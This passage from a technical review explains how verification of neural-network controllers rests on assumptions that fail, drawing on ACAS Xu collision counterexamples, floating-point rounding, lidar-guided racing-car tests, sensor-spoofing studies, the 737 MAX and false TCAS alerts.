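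Engineers had also tested the networks with 1.5 million simulated encounters. Those simulations used realistic manoeuvres and sensor noise, and put the probability of a near collision at about one in 10,000. Such a figure can't show whether the noise or the advice was to blame. For a fairer comparison, Bak and Tran ran their own batches of 1.5 million encounters under their five favourable assumptions, with random starting states. They ran a hundred batches for each of two cases:

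| | Same altitude throughout | Vertical separation shrinking |
|---|---|---|
| Near collisions per 1.5 million random encounters | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Highest own speed among them | 452.3 ft/s | 343.0 ft/s |
| Highest own speed found by the backward search | 881.6 ft/s | 964.1 ft/s |

With shrinking separation, an engineer who ran one batch would see no near collision more than nine times out of ten. Even 150 million encounters at the same altitude produced none with an own speed above 452.3 ft/s. On average, the aircraft in the same-altitude near collisions flew at 133 ft/s and the intruder at 998 ft/s. (The paper's wording swaps the two, but its numbers are clear.)

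These rates come from starting states spread evenly over the whole range, so they don't predict how often real aircraft would meet such situations. But they show that a system can look good on average and still cause some collisions. Engineers commonly judge collision avoidance by comparing the number of near collisions with and without the system, and in that comparison the encounter with the intruder behind would count as one failure among many successes.

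Nobody had proved that a whole sequence of advisories keeps the aircraft apart, and in some encounters it doesn't. These failures occurred without any false assumption about the world, since Bak and Tran's model had perfect sensors and perfect obedience to the advisories. The properties that Katz and colleagues had proved were still true.

The networks were an early research prototype, so the result doesn't apply to TCAS, which airliners carry, or to later versions of ACAS X. Because Bak and Tran didn't run their search on the original lookup table, their result doesn't show whether the networks introduced the dangerous advice or copied it from the table.

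### Making the proved property strong enough

One repair is to choose an open-loop property that implies safety over time. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) does this for networks that advise a pilot to climb or descend. Jeannin and co-authors had already proved that an aircraft stays safe if each advisory comes from a certain permitted set. A verifier then only has to show that the network always chooses from that set, without analysing the aircraft's motion again. This follows the basic assume-guarantee rule, since the earlier proof supplies the assumption that the network must satisfy. The resulting safety proof has no time limit, whereas closed-loop tools typically prove safety for a limited time.

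Christensen and colleagues instead make the network match the lookup table. They run it on every point of the table's grid and store a correction for each wrong answer in a small second table. In operation, the combined system, called a Safety Net, uses the correction if there is one and the network's answer otherwise. Their best networks matched at least 97% of the original table. The combined system was almost a thousand times smaller than the table for horizontal avoidance and more than ten times smaller for vertical avoidance.

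This system matches the table at the grid points by construction, but a real aircraft is nearly always between grid points. An earlier version of the technique used verifiers to cover the space between them, but only for one pair of speeds and for aircraft with no vertical separation left. The tables that Christensen and colleagues compressed are also up to four orders of magnitude smaller than those in the full specification. Even a perfect copy of a table would lead to a collision in any encounter where the table itself does.

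### Why deployed arithmetic differs from proved arithmetic

Katz and colleagues pointed out a further weakness in their proofs. Exact calculation would have been too slow, so their verifier used rounded numbers. It measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and restored its equations if the error exceeded one millionth. They wrote that this raises confidence in the results but doesn't guarantee soundness.

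Rounding also affects the deployed network, and a perfectly exact verifier wouldn't solve that problem. Computers usually store a network's numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant binary digits. Single precision keeps 24. It can store 2²⁴, which is 16,777,216, but the next number it can store is 16,777,218. When a computer adds 1 to 2²⁴, it has to round the result, and the standard rule takes it back to 2²⁴. The order of the operations then decides the answer:

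(2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ = 0

(2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 = 1

With real numbers, both lines equal 1. Each neuron in a network adds up many products, in an order that depends on the processor, the software library and even the number of inputs processed at once. Processors that add numbers in parallel may use a different order each time.

Rounding can break even simple properties of the functions in a network. In real arithmetic, the function x / (1 + |x|), which some networks use between layers, never decreases as x increases. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows that it can decrease in single precision. The computed value is 0.9375 at x = 15 but 0.93749994 at about x = 15.000003. An error this small rarely matters by itself, but a network performs many thousands of such operations, and a proof about real numbers does not limit the total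 error.

### Certified networks that misbehaved when deployed

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, were the first to show that rounding can make a verifier's robustness claims false. A network is robust at an image if no small change to the image alters its classification. Jia and Rinard trained networks on handwritten digits and small photographs, used a verifier that is complete in theory, and ran each network with five standard implementations of the same calculation. In 82 of 320 tests, they found a slightly changed image that the running network classified differently, although the verifier had ruled this out. All five implementations failed some tests, and the one with the largest rounding errors, a fast method for graphics processors, accounted for 32 of the 82 failures.

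The network was only just robust at these images, so the errors involved were tiny. Jia and Rinard reject the idea of verifying a slightly larger range of changes than one claims, because nothing guarantees that this margin exceeds the rounding error, and the network's supplier can make the error much larger.

Szász and colleagues, whose theorem on sound verifiers came up earlier, built networks whose behaviour depends on the computer that runs them. One classified 98.11% of test images correctly at one precision and 0.11% at another. Changing the number of images processed together switched a different network between the same two results. Every verifier they tested missed the harmful behaviour in at least some of the networks.

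The risk from such failures depends on who made the network. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested a certifier with a computer-checked proof that it is correct for real numbers. On three networks trained in the ordinary way, he found false certificates only for input changes far too small to matter in practice, and none at the sizes researchers normally use. After he deliberately altered the networks, the same search refuted between 0.25% and 7.9% of the certificates, while the networks' accuracy fell by less than two percentage points.

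An engineer who trains a network and controls the computer it runs on therefore faces much less risk from rounding than one who accepts a network from an untrusted supplier. But Murray's search can't rule out rarer failures, and a certifier that uses real-number arithmetic can't distinguish the ordinary networks from the altered ones.

### Fixed-point arithmetic and checks of the actual code

A designer can avoid much of the problem by using fixed-point numbers, which are all whole multiples of one small step. Adding them is like adding whole numbers, so the order of addition makes no difference unless a total becomes too large to store. Multiplication still needs rounding, but the error has a known limit. Fixed point is also simpler to analyse because, as *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) explains, each binary digit of a fixed-point sum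 depends only on the matching digits and a carry, whereas floating-point addition must first align the two numbers.

Szász and colleagues say that fixed-point arithmetic allows sound verification of the deployed network. Jia and Rinard also recommend coarse number formats, chosen so that rounding removes any difference between the verifier's calculations and the running network's. Verification can be both sound and complete for extremely coarse networks with binary values. But the designer has to train the network for the coarser format, and Jia and Rinard noted in 2020 that researchers had studied such training much less than ordinary training.

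Bak and Tran's method and the Safety Net avoid some of the difficulty by running the network instead of reasoning about its layers. Their results still depend on the arithmetic of the machine that did the checking. If the aircraft's computer adds numbers in a different order, the ranking of two advisories with nearly equal scores could reverse.

A more direct approach is to verify the program that runs the network. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code with known answers. On average, a verifier gave the correct answer for 11%, a wrong answer for 3%, and no answer for the rest, so roughly one in five verdicts was wrong. The verifiers couldn't reliably handle more than a single layer. Manino and colleagues conclude that the verifiers aren't ready for this task, although they have improved over the years.

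### Certificates that allow for rounding

Murray's own certifier adds a bound on rounding error to a fast existing test. Let m be the margin by which the winning class outscores a competitor, and let L be a Lipschitz constant, which limits how quickly that margin can change with the input. If the input changes by at most ε, the margin shrinks by at most Lε. In exact arithmetic, the classification is therefore robust if m > Lε for every competing class.

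Rounding can shift the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so no larger value of L can account for it. Murray instead subtracts two more terms:

m − Lε − (E₁ + E₂) > 0

Here m is the margin that the deployed network computes. E₁ bounds the effect of rounding at the given input, and E₂ bounds it at every input within ε. If m is 2, L is 5 and ε is 0.3, the ordinary test leaves 2 − 5 × 0.3 = 0.5. The certifier then accepts the input if E₁ + E₂ is 0.2, but not if it is 0.6.

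The certifier rejected every known false certificate in Murray's tests and takes only milliseconds per input, but it certifies fewer inputs. The table gives the share of test inputs certified in single precision. The last column uses extra measurements that an engineer can take before deployment by running the network at higher precision.

| Data | Real numbers assumed | Rounding included | With measurements |
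|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Clothing | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| Small photographs | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| Physics measurements | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| Handwritten characters, 62 classes | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| Handwritten characters, 47 classes | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |

The theorem holds only if the computer rounds to the nearest number under the usual standard and no number becomes too large to store. The certifier checks the second condition. The functions between layers must also cause no rounding, which is true of ReLU but not of smooth functions such as the sigmoid. The error limits hold for any order of addition within a layer, which deals with one of the main problems that Szász and colleagues found. The limits don't cover software that merges several operations into one, or special methods for particular processors.

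TensorFlow's single-precision code can break these conditions because it replaces extremely small numbers with zero. Murray therefore ran the networks with a separate program that follows the standard. He checked the main theory in Rocq (formerly Coq), but has extended it to libraries like TensorFlow only on paper. The certifier is a Python program with no machine-checked proof.

Some older tools also allow for rounding, but they may certify much less. When Murray compared his certifier with GPUPoly, part of the ERAN toolset, GPUPoly's single-precision mode certified almost nothing on four of five image networks. Szász and colleagues had earlier tested two related ERAN methods, DeepPoly and DeepZ, and both missed harmful behaviour that appeared at a different precision or order of addition. A tool can be sound for one kind of arithmetic and not for another, so Jia and Rinard ask developers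 to state exactly which implementations their results cover. The leading general verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, still assume that the network computes with real numbers.

Neither Murray's method nor the ERAN analysis he compared it with certified any inputs at half precision, which keeps only 11 significant binary digits. Specialised AI processors often use formats of 16 bits or fewer because they are faster, so the guarantee is weakest on hardware where rounding errors are largest.

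## Physical experiments with faulty and spoofed sensors

Rounding rarely changes a network's output much unless someone has tampered with the network, but a shiny wall can be enough to make a sensor wrong by metres. Researchers have tested verified controllers on real vehicles to see how they handle such errors, and others have caused the errors on purpose.

### A verified racing car in a real hallway

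Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, proved closed-loop safety for several neural controllers and then let the same controllers steer a real F1/10, the type of small racing car that Watson and colleagues later simulated. The car's only sensor in the experiment was a lidar that measures distance along 1,081 beams spread over 270°. If a beam meets nothing within 5 m, the reading is 5 m. A network turned some of these distances into a steering angle ten times a second. Constant throttle gave the car a top speed of about 2.4 m/s.

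The proof needed a model of the car and a model of the sensor. The car model was a standard set of equations for a car with front steering at low speed. The sensor model used the car's position and heading to compute which wall each beam would hit and at what distance. The track consisted of hallways joined by right-angled turns. Ivanov and colleagues wanted to prove that a car starting anywhere in a 20 cm range in the middle of a hallway would stay at least 30 cm from the walls for seven seconds, which is long enough to take a turn and get about halfway down the next hallway.

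They trained 12 networks, each using 21 beams, by reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error. The training took place in simulation and used two algorithms, DDPG and TD3. The verifier, Verisig, split the 20 cm range into intervals of 0.5 cm or less and analysed each one separately, taking between one and two and a half hours per interval on average. It proved seven networks safe, failed to finish on four and crashed on one. The networks took up only about a tenth of the computing time. The sensor model was much harder to analyse, because a beam aimed near a corner may hit either of two walls and the verifier has to follow both possibilities. Verisig could handle at most about 40 beams.

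The real hallways had the same dimensions as the modelled ones, but they had reflective surfaces. Ivanov and colleagues tested the controllers first with most of these surfaces covered and then with them uncovered. Each controller made ten runs of seven seconds in each condition. A run counted as safe if the car didn't hit a wall.

| Training method | Neurons per layer | Proved safe | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, surfaces uncovered |
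|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 64 | yes | 9/10 | 0/10 |
| DDPG | 64 | yes | 9/10 | 2/10 |
| DDPG | 64 | no | 10/10 | 8/10 |
| DDPG | 128 | no | 10/10 | 8/10 |
| DDPG | 128 | no | 7/10 | 4/10 |
| DDPG | 128 | no | 9/10 | 0/10 |
| TD3 | 64 | yes | 8/10 | 9/10 |
| TD3 | 64 | yes | 10/10 | 9/10 |
| TD3 | 64 | yes | 10/10 | 9/10 |
| TD3 | 128 | yes | 9/10 | 9/10 |
| TD3 | 128 | yes | 9/10 | 9/10 |
| TD3 | 128 | no | 9/10 | 9/10 |

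With the surfaces covered, 109 of the 120 runs (91%) were safe. Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification is strongly correlated with safe performance when the surroundings match the model. The results do suggest that the model was fairly accurate, but they don't show that the proofs themselves helped. Controllers without a proof were safe in 45 of 50 runs, about as often as controllers with one, which were safe in 64 of 70. This isn't surprising, since a verifier that runs out of time has not found anything wrong with the network. The experiment also used a more lenient definition of safety than the theorem, because a car that passed 10 cm from a wall broke the proved property but still counted as safe.

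With the surfaces uncovered, two of the verified controllers dropped from nine safe runs each, one to zero and the other to two. The other five verified controllers still had nine safe runs each, and three controllers without a proof still had eight or nine. The training method predicted the outcome much better than the proof did. TD3 controllers were safe in 54 of 60 runs, and DDPG controllers in 22 of 60.

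For both verified controllers that collapsed, the proof succeeded only after the starting intervals were cut from 0.5 cm to 0.2 cm. Ivanov and colleagues interpret this as a sign that a network overreacts to small changes in its input. But the verifier failed even at 0.1 cm on the two controllers that kept eight safe runs, so the sign isn't reliable.

Nine safe runs out of ten are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true safety rate anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%, so the difference between eight and nine safe runs is not meaningful. The fall from nine to zero is far too large to attribute to chance. However, the experiments used only one car in one set of hallways, and a different building would have different reflections.

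### Beams that did not return

A lidar beam that hits a shiny surface may bounce away instead of returning to the sensor. The car then receives the maximum range, 5 m, as if the wall were not there. In the proof's sensor model, every beam measures the distance to the wall it hits, and this assumption failed for several beams at once. The failure was silent because 5 m is also the normal reading for a beam that points down an open hallway. A few missing beams near a corner can look like the way into the next hallway.

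Crashes still occurred in the covered hallway. Ivanov and colleagues attribute them to lidar faults as well, and they publish one of the scans that caused a crash.

They also reproduced the effect in simulation by deleting five beams at random around the turn, and they report results for four controllers. The two DDPG controllers were safe in 24% and 51% of simulated runs, compared with 0 and 4 safe runs out of 10 in the uncovered hallway. The two TD3 controllers were safe in 75% and 83% of simulated runs, compared with 9 out of 10 each in the hallway. The simulation thus ranked TD3 above DDPG, as the hallway runs had. The team also tried to train a controller that could tolerate missing beams, but neither training method succeeded.

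### Putting the noise into the model

When a proof fails because its sensor model leaves out real faults, the natural response is to add those faults to the model. Waite, Robey and colleagues (2023) did this in *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*, using the recordings from the 2019 experiment. They kept the ideal sensor model and added a network that predicts which beams will go missing at each position of the car. The combined model sets those beams to the maximum range. They also trained a second network, a denoiser, to restore the missing distances before the controller receives them.

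Verisig then proved that one of the TD3 controllers, together with the denoiser, takes the turn safely under the modelled noise from any starting position in the 20 cm range. The theorem now accounts for missing beams, which is an improvement, but it assumes that they go missing where the noise model predicts, and the evidence for that is weaker.

There were only 115 recorded runs, and Waite and colleagues used all of them for training, so none were left for a separate test. The recordings did not include the car's true position either. The team had to estimate it from the lidar data, using the same models of the car and sensor as before. As a substitute for a test, they simulated four of the 2019 controllers with the noise model and compared the results with the real runs:

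| Controller | Safe in the real hallway | Safe in simulation with modelled noise |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG, 64 neurons | 80% | 88% |
| TD3, 64 neurons | 90% | 92% |
| TD3, 128 neurons | 90% | 98% |
| DDPG, 128 neurons | 0% | 29% |

The simulation overestimated safety in all four cases. The first three gaps could easily be due to chance. The last probably isn't, because a controller that was really safe 29% of the time would have only about a 3% chance of failing ten times in a row. The simulated noise may therefore be milder than the real noise in the hallway in situations where a weak controller tends to fail.

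The controller in the new proof had already completed nine of ten runs in the uncovered hallway without a denoiser, so it was an easier case to repair than some others. Waite and colleagues left a trial on a real car to future work, so nobody yet knows whether the denoiser would have prevented any of the original crashes.

### Late commands

The racing-car proof also assumes that a new steering command arrives every tenth of a second. At 2.4 m/s the car travels 24 cm between commands, or 48 cm if the computer misses one update.

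Maghsoumi and Fallah (2026), in *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing*, argue that such delays matter more than most racing researchers acknowledge. Simulators usually assume that every calculation takes the same time and that all parts of the system update together. On a real car, perception, planning and control compete for the same processor, and the delay varies from one cycle to the next. The car's stability often depends on the worst delay, which an average hides. If a car moving at 15 m/s normally responds in 20 milliseconds, it travels 30 cm before each response, but 3 m during a single cycle that takes 200 milliseconds.

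They also describe a "performance flip", in which the controller that ranks best in simulation does worse than others on the real car. This can happen when training has exploited conditions that exist only in the simulator, such as unrealistically smooth motion or perfect sensing.

The paper presents a framework and no new experiments, so it doesn't show how often delays cause crashes. The six earlier racing studies it compares all used real hardware, but only three dealt fully with timing. Maghsoumi and Fallah recommend that researchers publish the whole distribution of delays, including the slowest 1%. A designer using a delay-tolerant safety filter like the one described earlier would need this data.

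### Lidar under attack

The reflections in the hallway were accidental, but in sensor spoofing someone deliberately feeds a sensor false signals so that it reports something untrue. Lidar measurements rely on the assumption that the light the sensor receives is its own, returning from a real object. Published attacks that break this assumption make nonexistent objects appear or real objects disappear.

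Which spoofing attacks work on a lidar depends partly on the sensor's age. A team from the University of California, Irvine, and Keio University tested nine commercial lidars, according to a university statement carried by Newswise (2024). The researchers could make a chosen false object, such as a pedestrian or the front of a car, appear only on first-generation sensors. Newer sensors vary the timing of their pulses and mark them so that each sensor can recognise its own, which blocked the attack. The team could still hide five real cars from a newer sensor.

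These were results about sensors, and a sensor error doesn't always become a driving error. In 2025, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, took the work to moving vehicles. According to their survey of earlier experiments, nobody had attacked a vehicle moving faster than 5 km/h or one that self-driving software was actually controlling. They did both, but in separate tests:

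| Effect on the lidar | Who drove | Top speed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real object disappears | A person | 60 km/h | At least 96% success until the car was 20 m away |
| Real object disappears | Self-driving software | 5 km/h | The vehicle ran into an inflatable car |
| False wall appears | A person | 60 km/h | The wall appeared in the data about 20 m ahead |
| False wall appears | Self-driving software | 15 km/h | The vehicle stopped and stayed there during the attack |

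Twenty metres is roughly the braking distance at 60 km/h, so a car that first detects an obstacle at that distance can barely stop in time. Without the attack, the self-driving vehicle stopped 7 m short of the inflatable car. As in the earlier dirty-lens example, the braking software may well have satisfied its contract both with and without the attack.

Sato and colleagues consider the same consequences very likely at high speed. The inference is reasonable, since the attack affected the sensor as strongly at 60 km/h as at lower speeds, but they could not confirm it by experiment because their test road was too short and too easily damaged. The self-driving vehicle was a development platform with open-source software that detected obstacles by lidar alone, and the road was private, straight and flat. The researchers note that commercial robotaxis may have countermeasures. Before publishing,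 they informed companies that use lidar.

In their tests against a newer lidar that marks its pulses, a modified attack hid a pedestrian every time at distances over 40 m when the car drove at 60 km/h, but only half the time between 20 and 30 m. At that closer range, the detection software found the pedestrian only 49% of the time with no attack, so the close-range figures reflect the detector's performance as much as the attack's.

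*Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) deliberately used mirrors to mislead a lidar, exploiting the kind of surface that caused trouble in the hallway. The paper acknowledges that it tested only one family of sensors, at low speeds and in clear, dry weather. The risk of a collision after sudden braking on a motorway remains untested.

### Traffic signs and commercial cars

An attack on a camera-based system can leave the camera itself working correctly. If someone alters a traffic sign to fool the recognition network, the camera still records the sign accurately, but the attack breaks the assumption that the network reads the sign as a person would. This is a failure of conformance, which researchers already struggled to establish for ordinary images.

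*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered signs consistently fooled a commercial car's recognition system in real driving. A test on one car can't show whether the weakness is general. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four commercial vehicle models from some of the best-selling brands in the United States. They tried 30 combinations of attack, sign and vehicle, using published attacks meant to hide stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs.

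The attack had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations and worked every time in the other two, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% in tests on research models. The overall rate doesn't show the risk to a particular car. For one of the two successful combinations, the original paper had reported a success rate below 20%, so tests on research models can also underestimate the risk.

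Wang and colleagues found a likely reason for the many failures. The commercial systems remember a detected sign until the car has passed it. To hide a sign, an attack must therefore succeed at every moment when the system could detect it, while a false sign needs to be detected only once. If there were five such moments and an attack had an independent 50% chance of success at each, it would hide a real sign about 3% of the time but make a false one appear about 97% of the time.

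The memory thus protects against missed signs by assuming that any sign detected once is really there. Wang and colleagues tested only sign-hiding attacks on the vehicles, so the low success rate they found doesn't show how well the vehicles resist false signs. When they recalculated earlier results to account for the memory, some attacks with published success rates of 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less. Scoring the network one image at a time can therefore give a badly wrong estimate of how an attack affects the car.

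### Satellite positioning and motion sensors

A satellite receiver assumes that its signals come from satellites. Spoofing can give it a false position, but most self-driving vehicles combine that position with other measurements. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) report in *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge", a type of survey) that this reduces the effect of spoofing, and that attackers can usually control the false position only to within metres.

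An error of a metre or two is enough to take a car out of its lane, even if the attacker can't choose exactly where the car ends up. A car 1.8 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has 85 cm to spare on each side.

Combining sensors also introduces a weakness, because the software typically gives more weight to whichever sensor appears most certain at the moment. The hidden assumption is that a sensor that appears certain is also correct. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in another *SoK*, describe a published result for software that combined satellite positioning, lidar and motion sensors. When the lidar and motion sensors were both uncertain, the satellite position dominated, and a false one could take over the estimate. Zhang and colleagues report that such attacks have led to vehicles leaving the road.

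Feedback control can reduce or amplify the effect of a sensor error. A drone's controller ignores much of the rapid noise in its motion sensors, just as it ignores small gusts. But if a sensor falsely reports a tilt, the controller corrects for a tilt that isn't there, and Xiao and colleagues note that it can then shake the drone instead of stabilising it. Errors also build up when a sensor measures a rate of change. After a minute, a constant gyroscope error of 1° per second puts the heading out by 60°, and a constant accelerometer error of 0.1 m/s² puts the position out by 180 m. Xiao and colleagues call this growth exponential. Simple accumulation is slower, but the error still eventually exceeds any fixed bound if nothing corrects it.

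### From a false reading to a collision

Zhang and colleagues reviewed 121 papers on attacks and defences, and traced how each sensor error would have to pass through perception, tracking, prediction and planning to change the vehicle's motion. They mainly criticise researchers for usually stopping testing too early. Of 59 attacks on object detection or positioning, researchers had tested only four against a system that combines several types of sensor.

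Several ordinary features of a self-driving system make attacks harder. Tracking software tolerates an object that vanishes for a moment, so an attacker usually has to keep the object hidden for longer. A false object has to appear close ahead to cause hard braking, and nearby objects are the hardest to fake because the sensor records them in so much detail. Some errors, such as a misread sign or a wrong prediction of another car's path, cause a collision only in particular traffic situations.

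Research prototypes often lack these features. For instance, Zhang and colleagues examined Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. Apollo uses the neural path predictor that earlier researchers had attacked, but only for nearby objects on roads without clear lane markings, and it may make no prediction for an object that is barely moving. One published attack depends on a false prediction for a parked car, so it probably wouldn't affect Apollo.

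None of this is a guarantee. Nobody designed Apollo's rules as a defence, and a software update could remove them without anyone noticing. The analysis also rests on expert judgement. Two specialists worked through each attack by hand, and 15 others reviewed a sample, often of attacks from their own papers. Nearly all the reviewers found the analysis correct, but only about half were satisfied with its treatment of uncertainty. The analysis also leaves out vehicles in which one network turns sensor data directly into driving commands.

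It is well established that individual sensors, including those on moving cars, can be made to produce false readings. A few demonstrations also show complete vehicles responding dangerously. Almost no experiments have tested, at normal road speed, a self-driving vehicle that uses several types of sensor.

### Defences and their own assumptions

Newer lidars are the defence with the clearest experimental support, since they stopped the chosen false objects in the test of nine sensors. This protection assumes that an attacker cannot predict the pulses' timing or imitate their markings, but the 2025 study overcame the markings on one sensor at longer distances. Sato and colleagues point out that manufacturers introduced both features to stop lidars from interfering with one another, not for security. More elaborate markings would require more laser power, which eye safety limits, or reduce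 the sensor's range. Cars with older lidars also stay on the road for years.

With redundancy, several sensors measure the same thing, so that correct readings can outvote a false one. Xiao and colleagues state that this assumes some of the sensors are untouched, and the resilient-estimation theorem described earlier gives the exact limit on how many can be compromised. A vehicle with many sensors may still have little redundancy. Sato and colleagues note that when a car has several lidars, each area is likely to be covered by only one of them, because overlapping beams would interfere. Electrical interference can also travel along shared wiring to every sensor in a redundant group. A camera is a better backup for a lidar than a second lidar, but it needs light.

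Xiao and colleagues write that redundancy is also expensive to add and maintain. They give the example of a drone, where extra motion sensors require a new circuit board and changes to the flight software. They suggest building several differently tuned sensing elements into one sensor, so that a disturbance that affects one leaves another working.

Consistency checks look for readings that don't fit together. A real car blocks the view of whatever is behind it, moves smoothly and doesn't vanish between one image and the next. Many attacks produce objects that flicker or break these rules, so a check can often catch them. A check can also compare a reading with the one the vehicle's last command should have produced. These checks assume that false readings look different from ordinary noise, but a gradual error may not. If a camera slips in its mount so slowly that each distance reading is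 off by only 1 cm more than the last, a check that looks for jumps of half a metre won't raise an alarm, even when the error reaches 5 m after 500 readings. Zhang and colleagues add that these checks work best outdoors, where there are plenty of other features to compare with.

Vehicles could also compare their sensor readings with those of nearby vehicles. This would help against an attack on a single car, but it assumes that communication is reliable and that the other vehicles don't send false data.

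Sato and colleagues recommend that a vehicle check whether its lidar is usable and respond if it isn't, for example by slowing down as a human driver would in fog. Hiding an object leaves a distinctive random pattern in the data, much like radio jamming, and they expect software to detect it fairly easily. Their recommendation is probably the most practical of the suggestions, though they did not test it on a vehicle, and *Seeing is Deceiving* likewise left its countermeasures to later work. The recommendation assumes that slowing down is safe where the car is, which may not be true in fast traffic. It also lets anyone who can disturb the sensor bring the car almost to a halt, which may be one of an attacker's aims.

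## Records of assumptions failing in deployed systems

In the experiments above, researchers broke an assumption on purpose or watched in case it broke. Assumptions also fail in ordinary service, and regulators, investigators and manufacturers record some of those failures. Their records show how assumptions about sensors, signals and roads fail, and who finds out. As far as is publicly known, none of the recorded systems had a formal proof about a neural network, and most contain no neural network, so the records can't show how often verified neural layers fail.

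### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a flight-control function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false sensor reading. Boeing had added MCAS to make the MAX handle like earlier 737s when its nose was high. A small vane on each side of the nose measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS relied on only one of the two vanes at a time.

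On the Indonesian Lion Air flight, the vane in use read about 21° too high. Indonesian investigators concluded that a repair shop had probably miscalibrated it. On the Ethiopian flight, one vane's reading jumped to about 75° while the other's was about 15°.

Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would recognise and correct an unwanted MCAS command within about four seconds. A US House committee reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's own test pilots had needed more than ten seconds in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to the unwanted command without the false sensor reading that would cause it. In the real flights, the false reading also set off a stall warning and made the two pilots' speed and altitude displays disagree.

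The design was therefore safe if either the vane's reading was correct or the pilots reacted quickly. These two assumptions were not independent, because a vane fault also set off many cockpit alarms and made a quick reaction much less likely. An engineer who multiplied their probabilities of failure would have greatly underestimated the risk.

A comparison of the two vanes would have exposed the fault at once. Boeing had intended every MAX to warn its pilots when the vanes disagreed, but a software error limited the warning to aircraft with an optional display. Boeing discovered the error in 2017 and planned to correct it in a later update. The crew who flew the Lion Air aircraft the day before the crash encountered the same fault and regained control by switching off the electric motor that MCAS used, but they left this out of their maintenance report.

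The pilots received several alarms, but none identified the cause, and MCAS itself had no means of detecting it. The redesigned function compares the readings from both vanes and switches off if they differ by more than 5.5°. It also acts only once each time the nose rises too high, and the pilots can always overpower it with the control column.

### Collision alerts and the signals behind them

Airliners carry a Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which sends radio queries that the transponders of nearby aircraft answer. TCAS uses the time each reply takes to calculate the aircraft's distance, and reads its altitude from the reply. If another aircraft is about to come too close, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb, descend or hold a vertical speed. Pilots train to follow it at once, even when it contradicts an air traffic controller's instruction.

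TCAS assumes that every reply comes from a real aircraft at the distance and altitude the reply implies, but replies contain nothing that would let a receiver confirm who sent them. In January 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency described two weaknesses of this kind in its advisory *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) II*. False signals could make nonexistent aircraft appear and might trigger unwanted resolution advisories. On aircraft with older transponders, they could also switch resolution advisories off.

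The second weakness can be removed by installing a newer transponder or by upgrading to ACAS X, the newer family for which researchers built the ACAS Xu prototype networks. CISA had no mitigation for the first. Better decision-making software would not remove it, since even a fully verified network would steer away from an aircraft that wasn't there. CISA judged both weaknesses unlikely to be exploited outside a laboratory because they require very specific conditions, and it knew of no attack that had used them.

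Within two months of the advisory, false alerts occurred outside a laboratory, apparently without any attacker. They affected flights near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, where a collision between an airliner and an Army helicopter had killed 67 people in January 2025. In a letter (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), Representatives Rick Larsen and Bennie Thompson reported ten false resolution advisories and three go-arounds, in which a pilot abandons a landing, during the first week of March. The aircraft included airliners and US Coast Guard aircraft. One airline crew, at about 1,200 ft, told controllers that "there was something diving straight onto us", according to FLYING's *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts* (2025).

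Officials publicly disagreed about who was responsible. At a Senate hearing on 27 March 2025, Senator Ted Cruz blamed counter-drone equipment tests that the Secret Service and the Navy had run on 1 March. According to FlightGlobal, he said the Navy had used the same radio band as TCAS even though the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had warned both agencies against it. Chris Rocheleau, then acting head of the FAA, confirmed this account. The Secret Service told FLYING that it had not tested any drone system in the capital region on 1 March.

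According to the letter of 14 April, the FAA had analysed the radio signals and traced the false alerts to counter-drone equipment that the Secret Service had activated at a nearby Defense Department site. By the FAA's account, the Secret Service had operated the equipment outside the agreed limits and had not notified the FAA. This finding is compatible with the denial, which covers only testing on a single day. Larsen and Thompson asked whether the activation had been a test or a response to a possible drone. The account that Rocheleau confirmed at the hearing is harder to reconcile with the denial, because it named both the date and the Secret Service. The Department of Homeland Security opened an internal investigation.

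The FAA had recognised the assumption in advance. It had approved the equipment only for certain frequencies, required filters to keep its signals out of neighbouring bands and expected a notification before each use. All three safeguards depended on the operator keeping to the agreement, and the FAA seems to have learned of the breach only from its effects. Nothing on board indicated the failure, because TCAS displayed an ordinary alert. A pilot in clear weather could look for the other aircraft, but would already be following the advisory.

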